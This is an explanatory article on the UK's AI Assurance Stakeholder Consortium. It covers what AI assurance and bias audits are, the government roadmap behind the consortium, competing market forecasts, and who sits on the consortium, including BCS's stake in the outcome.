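# The UK's AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium

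## What was launched, and what AI assurance is

The AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium is a group of British professional, standards and research bodies set up to lay the foundations of a new profession, whose members would check whether artificial intelligence (AI) systems deserve trust. Its leader is BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, the professional body for computing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) launched the consortium on 8 June 2026, the day of the government's first AI Adoption Summit. The government abolished DSIT the following month. The AI minister now works under the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which together published an October speech by Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*.

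At the launch, BCS said the aim was to develop "a recognised AI assurance profession". DSIT convened the group for an initial year, which runs to June 2027. By then its members are to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills the work demands, and a map of the information that assessors need from the firms whose systems they check. BCS has since published a programme that also includes a process for registering practitioners, as well as recommendations on data standards, compatibility with schemes abroad and the route to formal recognition. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* set out the core of the plan in September 2025.

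### What the term means

AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is trustworthy and works as intended. The word "assurance" comes from accountancy, and BCS still explains the idea by comparing it to a financial auditor's independent verification of a company's accounts.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) explains what it means to measure, evaluate and communicate. Measuring means gathering evidence on how a system performs, including documents about its design and management. Evaluating means judging the risks and effects that the evidence points to, for instance against benchmarks in a technical standard. Communicating means giving the result to people who have to rely on it, in a report, a dashboard or perhaps one day a certificate. The methods range from open-ended exercises, such as listing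 the harms a system might cause, to formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement. An AI audit, a structured assessment against stated criteria, is one kind of assurance. In a bias audit, which is narrower, the auditor examines a system's inputs and outputs for unfair treatment of particular groups.

The same guide distinguishes trust from "justified trust", since people can trust a bad system or refuse to trust a good one. Assurance is supposed to produce justified trust, which rests on reliable evidence. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology added that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". For example, two assessors with no agreed way of measuring bias can only give their client their opinions.

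### One tool and three possible checkers

Suppose an employer wants to buy a tool that reads CVs and scores the applicants. Most organisations that use AI did not build it, according to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) from techUK, the technology industry's trade association. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, has audited firms that make recruitment software, and its *AI in recruitment outcomes report* lists products that score skills from written applications and CVs.

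The UK government's *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024) works through an example of such a purchase. The employer asks the supplier for evidence of a bias audit covering sex, ethnicity, age and disability. The audit shows that the tool may put disabled or neurodivergent applicants at a disadvantage, and the supplier discloses this. The employer buys the tool anyway but does not use it on applicants who declare a disability; a person reads their applications instead. The employer also tells applicants about the AI and the alternative route, so that they have a reason to declare. The supplier promises a new bias audit every six months.

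The officials did not say who had carried out the audit. Readers of the results would want to know whether it was the developer, the employer or an outside assessor.

The developer can see the most because it holds the training data, the algorithm, the model's parameters and the results of its own tests. But it also wants to sell the product, and the ICO's audits suggest that this can weaken its checks. Some developers treated a tool as accurate enough if it did "better than random", according to *AI in recruitment* (2026), an account of the findings on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. Some inferred applicants' gender or ethnicity from their names and used the guesses to look for bias, a method the regulator thought too inaccurate. Many checked only for gender, ethnicity and age, which would have missed the problem with disability in the officials' example. Developers also repeatedly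 tried to class themselves as only processing data on a customer's behalf, which would have moved legal duties on to the employer. The ICO (2024) reported that they accepted all of its nearly 300 recommendations at least in part. But the audits were voluntary, so firms with more to hide could decline to take part.

An employer sees much less of how the tool works than the developer does. It gets the scores and whatever papers the supplier hands over. The UK government advised buyers to ask what data the developer trained the model on, how accurate it is for different groups in the UK, and what its known limits are. The employer does know things about its own applicants that the developer may not: who applied, who reached an interview and who got the job. It has reason to want the truth, because a rejected applicant could bring a discrimination claim against it under the Equality Act 2010,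 but it has also paid for the tool and wants the hours it saves. Some employers may not know there is anything to check. The ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers for *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, and concluded that many were probably letting software make some decisions alone. Keystone Law's *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI* (2026) interprets the findings as showing that employers did not realise they were doing so.

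The outside assessor provides third-party assurance, meaning that it is independent of both the developer and the user. It can see only what those two allow. The UK government described a range of access, from "white box" access to a system's inner workings down to documents alone. An assessor with only the documents can confirm that the developer reports having run a bias test. One who can use the tool can submit pairs of CVs that differ in a single detail, such as a gap in employment, and compare the scores. One who can also examine the training data may find out why the scores differ. Developers often resist giving access beyond the documents because they worry about commercial secrets or security.

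A third-party assessor's independence is also limited. The developer or the employer will normally be the customer, so an assessor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient. This is one reason the consortium is writing a code of ethics as well as a list of skills.

### Certifying a person, a process, a firm or a product

An employer that cannot judge the audit for itself might look for a badge. The four possible kinds are easy to confuse because each could appear on the same sales brochure. The definitions of the first three come from the roadmap.

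| What the badge covers | In the CV-screening case | What the employer still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| A person: professional certification or registration | The individual who ran the bias audit has passed an assessment, or is on a register of people who meet the profession's standards | Whether this audit was a good one, and what it found |
| A process: process certification | The method used for the bias audit has a quality mark | Whether the person using it had the skill to do so, and what the audit found |
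| A firm: accreditation | UKAS, the national accreditation body, has confirmed that the assessor's firm is competent and impartial to do this kind of work | What the firm found in this tool |
| A product: product certification | The CV-screening tool itself has passed | Whether the tool still performs after an update, or with this employer's applicants |

The first row covers both professional certification and registration. Certification shows that someone has completed training or passed an assessment in a subject. Registration is a judgement of whether someone's existing skills, knowledge and experience meet a profession's standards, so a new graduate might be certified years before they could register.

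The consortium is working on the first row. The UK government judged the market not yet mature enough for process certification and accreditation to deliver their full benefits, and put certification of AI products "beyond the scope of this work". Any certification of individuals would come after the consortium's first year, probably starting with AI auditing. If everything goes to plan, the employer will eventually be able to hire a registered auditor to examine the CV-screening tool, but this programme won't produce approved tools for it to buy. If a supplier advertises an audit "by a registered professional", customers still won't know the result, because the auditor may have found the tool unfair.

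### What the consortium does not do

The consortium does not test AI systems, license anyone or make law, so it could not assess the CV-screening tool for the employer in the example. Some of its members do such work independently of the consortium. BSI, the national standards body, offers a service that tests algorithms and datasets. The consortium's code and register will be voluntary, so a consultant could ignore them and still sell bias audits. The employer's and developer's legal duties come chiefly from equality law and data protection law, which courts and regulators such as the ICO enforce.

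Some press coverage blurred the distinction between the consortium and AI assurance itself. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* says the consortium "aims to measure and evaluate the trustworthiness of AI systems", which describes AI assurance. The consortium's job is to help other people do that well. The article also says the "AI market" will reach £18.8 billion in gross value added (GVA, the value of an industry's output minus the goods and services it uses up) by 2035, but the government's forecast is for the much smaller AI assurance market. The launch announcement from BCS was inconsistent about that market's growth. It put the market at £1.01 billion in 2024 and repeated the £18.8 billion forecast, which implies more than eighteenfold growth, but it also quoted a techUK director who spoke of sixfold growth over the next decade.

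The AI Security Institute is the part of government that tests AI systems, but it concentrates on the security risks of the most advanced models, so it would not ordinarily test a recruitment tool. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute also has no legal power to compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill.

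### The adoption package and the argument from trust

The consortium was a small part of a large announcement. At the summit, ministers announced more than £200 million of support for businesses and workers taking up AI. This included £100 million for BridgeAI, a scheme that matches British companies with British AI suppliers, £20 million for an alliance on entry-level jobs, and £5 million for each of the government's AI Growth Zones. The UK government's press release for the summit, *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*, mentions the consortium only in the notes to editors and lists no funding for it. The package is a collection of separate schemes, although Computer Weekly called it a fund. BridgeAI does include some help with assurance for participating firms, and an £11 million fund for new assurance methods already existed under the 2025 roadmap.

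The consortium is part of the package because the government wants Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, and it argues that businesses and the public will not use AI without grounds to trust it. In *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (2026), the Technology Secretary called trust and reliability "absolutely critical to adoption" and gave that as the reason for backing the assurance industry. DSIT had argued in more detail two years earlier that organisations hold back because they doubt that a system will work or fear a public backlash. Ministers also expect adoption to help the assurance industry grow, since their £18.8 billion forecast for it assumes that the barriers to AI adoption come down.

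The government's own evidence supports this only moderately. The UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026) cites research in which the barrier firms named most often was that they had not identified a use for AI (71%), while 60% named a lack of skills and expertise. Ethical concerns ranked lower, alongside high costs and unclear regulation. An employer that sees no use for a CV-screening tool will not buy one just because the auditors have joined a register. *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit* names access to data, regulatory uncertainty and commercialisation as barriers and does not mention assurance.

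The government appointed eight "AI Champions" to cover its priority industries, and the plans they have been drawing up offer better support for the ministers' argument. Uncertainty about governance and assurance was among the barriers they had in common, according to techUK's *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package* (2026). That fits a narrower version of the argument, in which assurance helps firms that already know what they want AI for but hesitate because they are unsure whether a particular product is safe to use.

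Some distrust also has little to do with whether the products work. Kendall told the summit that a clear majority of the public expect AI to cut more jobs than it creates or enhances, and warned that people would be more reluctant to adopt AI if the government ignored such worries. Even a good bias audit of a CV-screening tool does not address the fear of job losses. An honest audit will also sometimes lead to less use of AI. In the officials' own recruitment example, the employer responded to the findings by removing a group of applicants from the system and having a person review their CVs.

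## Why the government chose to build a profession first

The plan for a profession is four and a half years older than the consortium. In December 2021 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body that advised on data and AI, published *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem*, which described how Britain could grow an AI assurance industry. Its priorities were demand from buyers, a competitive market of suppliers, technical standards, professionalisation, regulation and independent research. Professionalisation means giving an occupation shared standards of competence and conduct, with a way to show who meets them. The CDEI thought AI assurance would need this because customers often cannot judge the quality of the service they have bought. Some industries accredit firms and others have chartered professions, but the CDEI thought it "too early to tell" which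 model would suit AI.

The CDEI hoped for a thriving AI assurance industry within five years, by December 2026. Its example of success was cyber security, which employed 43,000 full-time workers in Britain in 2019 and contributed nearly £4 billion to the economy.

By 2024 the CDEI had become a unit inside DSIT. That November, DSIT published the first survey of the market, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*. The report drew on a poll of 1,347 business leaders, interviews with 30 more, focus groups with 35 members of the public, and an estimate of the market's size by the consultancy Frontier Economics. DSIT concluded that demand was weak, that independent suppliers were too few and of uncertain quality, and that different industries and countries used different words for the same things. To improve supply, it promised a "roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance" by the end of the year.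 It said it would explore every option but named only professionalisation.

In January 2025 ministers included support for AI assurance in the AI Opportunities Action Plan, their programme for getting Britain to use more AI. According to techUK's *One year on*, the roadmap follows from commitment 29 of that plan. DSIT published the roadmap on 3 September 2025, about eight months late.

The roadmap began as a remedy for limited supply, so it covers buyers only briefly, although DSIT's own survey had found many problems among them. Only 44% of the business leaders surveyed felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing rules. Almost all (98%) knew what a risk assessment was, but only 62% had heard of bias audits and 35% of red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its faults. Companies that have never heard of bias audits will not look for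 a registered bias auditor. DSIT left that problem to other projects, including an online guide to assurance and a self-assessment tool for small firms. The problem persists, and techUK's *Growing the UK’s AI assurance market in defence and security* (2026) found both supply and demand still limited in that sector.

### The four barriers

The roadmap names four barriers to a bigger and better market in third-party assurance: quality, skills, information access and innovation.

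Buyers cannot tell which AI assurance services are good. People can already earn relevant certificates, but the UK government found that UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, had accredited none of the organisations that award them. The certificates may still be sound, but UKAS has not checked the organisations behind them, so an employer choosing between two certified auditors has to judge the certificates as well as the auditors. Technical standards for AI are also unfinished, so it is unclear what an auditor should measure a system against.

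Skills are scarce because an assessor may need to understand machine learning, law, governance and technical standards. Providers told the government that they struggled to find people with the full range, and small firms had particular difficulty. Many providers train their own staff, as research with the Alan Turing Institute confirmed for AI auditors, and outsiders have no clear route into the field. The government also worried that the AI workforce lacks diversity, since assessors who resemble the developers may share their assumptions and miss the same risks.

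Even skilled assessors have trouble getting information from clients. Some clients guard their trade secrets, some put delivery of the product first, and some do not realise that their systems carry risks. Others would share but don't know what an assessor needs and worry about handing over too much. They may not have kept the records. DSIT suggested in 2024 that access to information also affects who sells assurance. Developers may be the largest group of suppliers because they know how they built their models.

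Innovation in assurance matters because methods that work on current AI systems may fail on future ones. In its roadmap, the government said that AI performing at human level or above on most cognitive tasks was increasingly likely to arrive in the near future. But it found that firms had little market incentive to invest in new assurance methods, and that Britain had few forums where developers and assessors could work on them together. It assigned this barrier to an £11 million fund and the other three to the consortium.

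Much of the evidence for these barriers comes from people with something to gain. Assurance firms described their own difficulties to officials at roundtables. As evidence of growing demand for professionalisation, the government cited certifications developed by the Alliance for Data Science Professionals and a call by BCS for AI assurance professionals to be registered. Both bodies are involved in issuing credentials, and the roadmap contains no evidence that buyers would pay more for a registered auditor. When the roadmap came out, BCS, which now leads the consortium, said that it reflected "long-standing recommendations from our members".

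The focus groups were small, but they are better evidence because their members had nothing to sell. Participants cared as much about who did the checking as about how it was done, and would not trust assurance that came only from a profit-seeking developer. That supports third-party assurance. It supports a register less directly, because participants said they judged technology by shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word of mouth or a quality mark. A job applicant is unlikely to know that a registered professional once audited the tool that screens their CV.

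### Where the 38% comes from

The roadmap cites an estimate that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. The figure comes from the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. Its *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023) examined a limited sample of tools from governments and multilateral bodies around the world. VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* puts the sample at 18. The tools ranged from practical guidance and questionnaires to software.

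Seven of the 18 tools that Kaye and Dixon sampled (more than 38%) mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three measures that scholars had found problematic when people use them out of context.

SHAP and LIME, two methods for explaining how an AI system reaches its conclusions, make up most of the count. IAPP's *The well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* reports that six of the 18 tools referred to one or both. The methods typically explain one decision at a time. For example, SHAP might show that a gap in employment lowered one applicant's score in a CV-screening tool. An auditor who assumed the tool treats every applicant the same way could be badly wrong.

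The remaining measure, the four-fifths rule, comes from American employment law. It treats a selection process as suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. If a tool shortlists 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 75% and the tool fails. Kaye and Dixon complained that the rule was spreading around the world as an easy automated test for discrimination, despite legal and technical doubts.

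Officials changed the finding as they repeated it. In 2024 DSIT stayed close to the original, writing that 38% of the tools reviewed "mention, recommend, or incorporate" problematic metrics. In the roadmap, the government dropped "mention" and wrote that the tools "may utilise" such metrics. It also cited the figure as evidence that "not all assurance tools on the market are effective". But a guidance document that merely refers to SHAP counts towards the 38%, and a study of official tools from several continents cannot show what share of the products on sale in Britain are faulty.

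The study lends some support to training people, although the government did not use it that way. SHAP and LIME have legitimate uses but mislead when someone applies them to the wrong question, a mistake that a well-trained auditor might notice. Official backing evidently did not prevent it, since governments and international organisations had published or promoted these tools.

### Three ways to raise quality

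The government considered three ways of showing buyers that an assurance service is good: certifying or registering the people who provide it, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms. It compared them in general terms, without estimating what each would cost or how many firms would take part.

Process certification would put a quality mark on a method, such as a bias audit or a performance test. Buyers would know better what they were getting, and two firms offering the same audit would do roughly the same things. British firms might also find it easier to sell abroad, because such marks are based on international standards. BSI already uses ISO/IEC 24027, an international document on measuring bias, in its algorithm testing service. The government thought a certificate based on that document could one day show that a provider's audits were consistent and repeatable.

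The government objected to certifying assurance methods because of cost, complexity and timing. It pointed to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, where approval took six months to a year on average and the expense put many firms off. Small assurance firms might be put off too, though the comparison is loose because the Common Criteria mainly cover products, not the methods of the people who check them. Assurance providers also tailor their work to each client and combine several processes, so it would be hard to say exactly what a certificate covered. Because best practice is still changing, a certificate could suggest that experts agreed on a method when they did not, and a firm that had paid for one would have a reason to keep using the method after better ones appeared.

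UKAS accreditation would apply to the firm, and buyers could look for accredited certification bodies on CertCheck, UKAS's public database. This too could help with exports. But UKAS has to assess firms against a standard, and the government found few suitable ones. It also doubted that a single set of requirements could fit firms doing work as different as testing a model's accuracy and reviewing a board's policies.

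An accredited body could instead certify an assurance firm's management system, meaning the procedures it uses to run its business. The government said this more modest option may be "the most feasible way" to raise quality among firms in the near term. But a firm can follow its procedures faithfully and still use a poor test for bias.

The government thought professionalisation had the greatest potential in the near term. A firm could show clients that its staff were qualified. Newcomers would have a recognised career to aim for, and they would know from government backing which courses were worth taking. Auditing, which the government considered more mature than the rest of AI assurance, could come first and later become one specialism in a wider profession.

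This route also had drawbacks. A profession needs courses, qualifications and continuing training, and many of these do not exist yet. Nobody has settled where AI assurance ends and data science, cyber security or privacy begins. The government also thought that setting up a regulated industry body and a professional standard immediately "may be premature". It treated the expense of certificates as a drawback of process certification but did not treat expense as a drawback of professionalisation, though its own research on auditors had found that relevant training was already expensive.

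The government judged the market too young for a finished version of any of the three. It put professionalisation first because parts of it are useful before the whole is complete. A code of ethics can guide people who are not on a register, and a list of skills can help a college design a course even if there is no exam, whereas a half-finished process certificate is of little use. The parts are also easier to correct. If the consortium leaves out an important skill, it can revise the list without withdrawing a certificate that firms have paid for.

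### Can a profession come before its standards?

Building the profession first raises a difficulty, because if the standards are too immature to certify a bias audit, it isn't obvious how anyone can test a person's ability to carry one out.

Two registered auditors, both competent and honest, could disagree about whether the CV-screening tool is biased. Suppose it has scored 50 men and 50 women, and shortlisted 20 of the men and 15 of the women. One auditor applies the four-fifths rule and reports a problem, because the women's success rate is 75% of the men's. The other tests whether chance could explain the gap, finds that it easily could with so few applicants, and reports no clear evidence of bias. If the tool had instead scored 10,000 of each and shortlisted 4,000 men and 3,600 women, the ratio would be 90%. The first auditor would then pass the tool, while the second would find that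 chance almost certainly does not explain the gap.

An examiner would have to decide which of them deserves to pass. Marking one method wrong would claim an agreement that doesn't exist, which is what the government feared from process certification. If the examiner accepts both, employers learn that an auditor is qualified but still cannot compare one auditor's report with another's. The pseudonymous blogger wildandempty makes a similar objection to the roadmap in *Auditing AI Without Illusions*, arguing that audits will remain hard to compare, however good the auditors are, without a common report template and evidence that others can re-run. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that has since joined the consortium, supports professionalisation but says organisations will have to create shared definitions and practices if market incentives are to replace regulation, according to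 Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace*.

A good exam can test judgement as well as method. Even without a single correct measure of bias, it could ask candidates to explain when the four-fifths rule is misleading, to choose a measure for a given case and defend the choice, and to tell the client how far to trust the result. Much of what an auditor has to know is older than AI, including basic statistics and discrimination law. Rules of conduct depend even less on technical standards. An auditor can disclose a conflict of interest, or refuse to report on something nobody tested, whatever experts decide about bias metrics. People can also keep learning after they qualify, whereas a certified process stays the same until someone certifies it again.

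Accountancy offers a partial precedent. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) quotes the accountancy body's head of technology policy, Esther Mallowah, who said that practitioners can already apply an international standard, ISAE 3000, to AI. ISAE 3000 covers assurance work other than audits of past financial accounts, and it sets out how to plan the work, gather evidence and report. It does not define an acceptable level of bias, so practitioners need separate criteria for that. Mallowah acknowledged a debate about whether existing standards are sufficient for AI.

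The reply works for a code of ethics and a skills framework, which the government asked for in the first year. It works less well for a certificate that employers will read as a promise about results. An early certificate could truthfully attest that its holder knows the main methods and their limits and has agreed to rules of conduct, but not that another certified auditor would have reached the same verdict. The roadmap leaves certification and registration until the foundations are in place, and the consortium has yet to decide between them. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the choice among the questions for one of its working groups.

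### How big is the market?

The government also presents the profession as a way to help a promising industry grow. DSIT estimated in 2024 that 524 firms sold AI assurance in Britain, employed 12,572 people and generated £1.01 billion in gross value added. Relative to the size of each country's economy, that made the British market larger than those of the United States, Germany and France.

Most of these firms are not the independent assessors that the roadmap is about. The largest group is 225 AI developers. Another 182 are diversified firms, which also sell other things, and 33 use AI and do their own assurance in-house. Only 84 specialise in AI assurance, and they account for £0.36 billion of the £1.01 billion. The government acknowledged in the roadmap that third-party firms were a relatively small part of the market but did not say how small. It also gave the number of assurance firms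 as 524 in the foreword and as "161 UK-based assurance firms" in the introduction, without explaining the difference.

An official study in 2023 found only 17 specialised AI assurance companies. By DSIT's account, the number grew fivefold in two years, though the researchers may have counted differently. But the estimates are getting old. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's procurement website, lists a £159,725 contract with Frontier Economics for AI assurance research that ended in March 2024, more than two years before the consortium began work.

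The two official forecasts for 2035 differ by a factor of almost three:

| Forecast GVA in 2035 | What it assumes | Multiple of the 2024 market | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| £6.53 billion (November 2024) | The market keeps growing at about the rate of the previous five years | 6.5 | About 18% |
| £18.8 billion (September 2025) | Barriers to widespread AI adoption come down | 18.6 | About 30% |

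The growth rates follow from the totals. Going from £1.01 billion to £18.8 billion in 11 years means multiplying by about 1.30 each year.

Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* bases its lower forecast on recent growth. If that pace continued, the market could reach £6.53 billion even if many of the current barriers persisted. The report identifies four barriers, which only partly match the roadmap's: unequal information between buyers and sellers, benefits that go to people who do not pay for assurance, uncertainty about the AI market, and failures of coordination. Its suggested remedies include consortiums and accreditation schemes for assurance products as well as professionals.

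In his foreword to the 2024 report, the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, wrote that the market could pass £6.53 billion "if action is taken". This implied that the growth depended on removing the barriers, but the figure was a forecast of what may happen even if they stay.

The £18.8 billion figure is harder to assess, because the government gave the condition for it in the roadmap but not the calculation. That condition concerns AI adoption in general. DSIT regards assurance as a derivative product, which people buy more of when they use more AI, so a forecast of much greater AI use will also include much more assurance. The forecast therefore doesn't show how much a register of auditors would add. Officials were also inconsistent about whether the figure was a minimum or a maximum. The roadmap's foreword says the market could reach "over £18.8 billion", while DSIT's written statement to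 Parliament on the same day, *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), says it could be worth "as much as £18.8 billion".

The figures in the launch announcement, BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, don't match because they come from the two different forecasts. The text uses the £18.8 billion, but techUK's Sue Daley is quoted on "six-fold" growth, which matches the older forecast that techUK (2024) had quoted when it came out. Daley attached the same condition to that growth as Kyle had.

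The forecasts look ambitious when compared with other industries. The whole British AI sector generated £11.8 billion of GVA in 2024, according to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024*, so the higher forecast would make AI assurance in 2035 considerably larger than all of British AI was in 2024. Cyber security, the industry the CDEI took as its example, has reached about £9.1 billion, and the UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* reports that it grew 17% in the latest year. Even the lower forecast for AI assurance requires slightly faster growth than that every year for 11 years. However, the AI sector's GVA doubled between 2023 and 2024, and if AI continues to grow at anything like that speed, growth of 30% a year for the firms that check it is not absurd.

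The higher forecast of £18.8 billion would also require about 234,000 workers if each generated about £80,000 of GVA, as AI assurance workers did in 2024. That is nearly three times as many people as the entire AI sector employed that year. Assurance firms would need fewer workers if they automated much of the work. Otherwise, the shortage of skilled staff that the government wants the consortium to help solve would keep the market well below £18.8 billion.

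## Who sits on the consortium and who oversees it

The consortium has a core group of six organisations and two individual experts, plus observers and an industry advisory group that techUK leads. The chair and vice-chair both come from BCS. The chair, Emma McGuigan, is a BCS fellow who recently retired after 30 years at the consultancy Accenture. She worked there as a developer and a chief technology officer, and spent her last five years on its global management committee, according to *Emma McGuigan*, a profile in the trade publication Computing. The vice-chair, Sharron Gunn, is the chief executive of BCS and a chartered accountant, so she belongs to a profession that already has exams, a code of ethics and a disciplinary process.

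At the launch, BCS published a statement from each core member:

| Core member | Main work | What it emphasised at the launch |
|---|---|---|
| BCS | Professional body for computing | A code of ethics, and eventually registrations and certifications |
| UKAS | National accreditation body | Standards and competencies that work across borders |
| BSI | National standards body | A consistent skills framework, and a way to tell credible AI governance from "unchecked claims" |
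| National Physical Laboratory (NPL) | National measurement institute | Rigorous, independent measurement of AI systems |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | Research on AI and society | Support for practitioners, and assurance in the public interest |
| Chartered Quality Institute (CQI) | Professional body for quality management | Assurance based on established quality management |
| Adam Leon Smith | Development of technical standards for AI | Cooperation with experts abroad |
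| Dame Wendy Hall | Professor of computer science at the University of Southampton | Clear expectations for skills, conduct and accountability |

Many of them described the future profession in terms of what they already do. For the CV-screening tool, the CQI might ask whether the developer has a procedure for retesting after each update, while NPL might ask whether anyone can measure the tool's bias reliably. The Ada Lovelace Institute would be more likely to ask what happens to the rejected applicants. A good assessor needs to ask all three questions, which is an argument for a mixed group. The institute had already studied how to professionalise AI assurance in *Going pro?* (2025), a discussion paper with the Center for Democracy and Technology that makes seven policy recommendations.

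BCS calls Leon Smith and Hall "independent" experts, presumably because they do not represent a member organisation. But Hall is a distinguished fellow of BCS, and Leon Smith chairs an advisory group of BCS fellows, according to the Alan Turing Institute. The chair, the vice-chair and both independent experts therefore all belong to BCS, which leads the consortium. Many senior people in British computing join BCS, which makes this overlap less surprising.

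### Who is missing from the core

No AI developer, specialist assurance firm, trade union or regulator has a seat in the core. The UK government had not promised them seats. In the roadmap, it said the members would include quality infrastructure organisations and existing professional bodies.

A good reason to keep assurance firms out of the core is that they could otherwise set entry requirements for their own market that their staff already met and newcomers did not. But they know things that a standards body may not, such as how often clients refuse to hand over training data and what an auditor can still find out without it.

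The industry advisory group is supposed to supply that knowledge. techUK says the group will connect companies that build assurance tools with buyers that use AI on a large scale, and will also represent companies that build AI. These companies want different things. The developer of the CV-screening tool would like to disclose as little as possible about how it works, while the auditor would like to see everything. If techUK has to give the consortium a single industry view on information access, one side's case may be dropped before the core members hear it.

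The ICO and three other regulators have their own forum, the DRCF, for coordinating their work on digital matters. It runs a group where their staff share skills in AI auditing. If that group and the consortium develop different ideas of a good audit, an employer could pay a registered auditor to check its CV-screening tool, receive a clean report, and then have the ICO find fault with the tool.

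Unions could speak for workers and job applicants, who are affected by AI systems' decisions. On the day of the launch, ministers made unions partners in the wider adoption package but not core members of the consortium. The Ada Lovelace Institute comes closest to representing the public. BCS itself recommends, in its policy proposals for responsible AI, that the government listen to civic society's concerns about algorithmic decisions.

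Several professional bodies with an interest in the field are also outside the core. ICAEW, the accountancy body, scheduled its own event for 6 July, four weeks after the launch, to discuss what good assurance looks like (*AI Assurance Conference*, 2026). The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, offers a certificate in AI governance that the government included among the existing qualifications relevant to auditors. If the consortium creates a new credential, it will have to decide how much weight to give existing ones like this.

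Some of these organisations may be among the observers, but BCS has not named the observers on its page about the consortium.

### What the consortium has made public

On that page, BCS names the core members, lists the tasks of five working groups and gives an email address for questions. The page has no terms of reference, budget or minutes, and the terms of reference do not appear to be public anywhere else. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the members vote, whether observers may speak, or who approves the final code of ethics. BCS also does not say who pays for the work or which member leads each working group.

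The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority run a similarly named group, the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, which started in May 2025 and has been much more open. Under its terms of reference, observers take no part in setting agendas and join the discussion only if the co-chairs invite them. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium List of participants* names the members and their employers, and the Bank published the *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) on 5 August, after a meeting in June.

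The BCS-led consortium has more reason than the Bank's group to explain how it makes decisions, because it is writing rules that could affect who gets work, while the Bank's group mainly discusses AI and informs regulators. The Bank's group has had a year longer to get organised, and the BCS-led consortium may yet publish similar documents.

BCS and techUK often shorten the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium's name to "AI Assurance Consortium", which is partly why it is easy to confuse with the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium*. The Bank's group looks at how financial firms use AI and what risks follow, and it has no role in creating a profession. techUK is involved in both, as it leads the industry advisory group of the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium and one of its directors, Sue Daley, sits on the Bank's group.

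The AIQI Consortium is a separate, international initiative that promotes the use of quality infrastructure, meaning standards, measurement and accreditation, for responsible AI. The government said in the roadmap that the new consortium would work closely with it. Leon Smith, who chairs AIQI, is well placed to arrange that. He is also deputy chair of Britain's national AI standards committee and leads two European standards projects connected with the EU's AI Act. The AIQI Consortium's *Consortium Chair and Vice-Chair* also profiles Richard Skalt of TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company.

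### BCS's stake in the outcome

BCS campaigned for registration before it led the consortium. It wants the state to require AI practitioners, including people who build AI as well as those who check it, to register with a professional body, preferably at chartered level. This goes further than the government has gone.

BCS already registers computing professionals and sells qualifications, including a foundation certificate in the ethical build of AI. It will be an obvious candidate to run a register of assessors if the consortium recommends one, and it could also offer certificates if the consortium prefers those.

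The choice between certification and registration is officially still open. But when the government published the roadmap, Gunn already expected the consortium to recommend "the right paths for registrations and certifications", as BCS reported. At the launch she said the members had a duty to create a profession that would ultimately have both. The ethics working group's instructions describe a register as "a likely mechanism" for showing that people follow the code. The international standards group is to draw on BCS's own work. No working group has the explicit task of considering whether the profession needs a credential.

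BCS continues to argue for one in public. In September 2026 its deputy president, Emma Logan, told a technology conference in Edinburgh that AI assurance had reached the point at which other fields acquired professional standards, comparing it with medicine and law. She cited a BCS survey in which four in five members wanted recognised ethical training or certification (O'Sullivan, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*, 2026). The survey covered computing professionals, not the employers who would hire them. Logan also said that organisations were "becoming desperate for assurance", but O'Sullivan's report gives no figures for this.

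Other members also have interests. BSI could use registered staff to promote its algorithm testing service. UKAS would gain work if the consortium recommended that only accredited bodies certify assessors, and it was already piloting accreditation for organisations that certify AI management systems. Outside the core, techUK had lobbied for a body of this kind, and its *Digital Ethics Summit 2026* (2026) lists the consortium among the institutions it had called for.

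The argument for using these organisations anyway is that they know how to do the work. A register needs people to assess applicants, a way to hear complaints and a procedure for removing members who break the rules. BCS has run such systems for years. A new body would have to build them from scratch, and the consortium has only a year to produce its first outputs. The government has seen the alternative in cyber security, where a dedicated body, the UK Cyber Security Council, developed its own professional standard. But almost any organisation experienced enough to design a register for computing professionals could also profit from running one, and the people who know which AI standards are coming are often those who write them.

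There are some safeguards. The consortium can only make recommendations, and its code will be voluntary, so it cannot force anyone to buy a BCS qualification. BCS is a charity with no shareholders, although charities also want members and income. The Ada Lovelace Institute does not sell certificates. UKAS assesses the impartiality of other organisations as part of its work, and the government noted in the roadmap that it could require trainers for a professional certificate to be accredited. Accreditation would be a weaker safeguard than usual here, because UKAS would be checking a scheme that it had helped to design.

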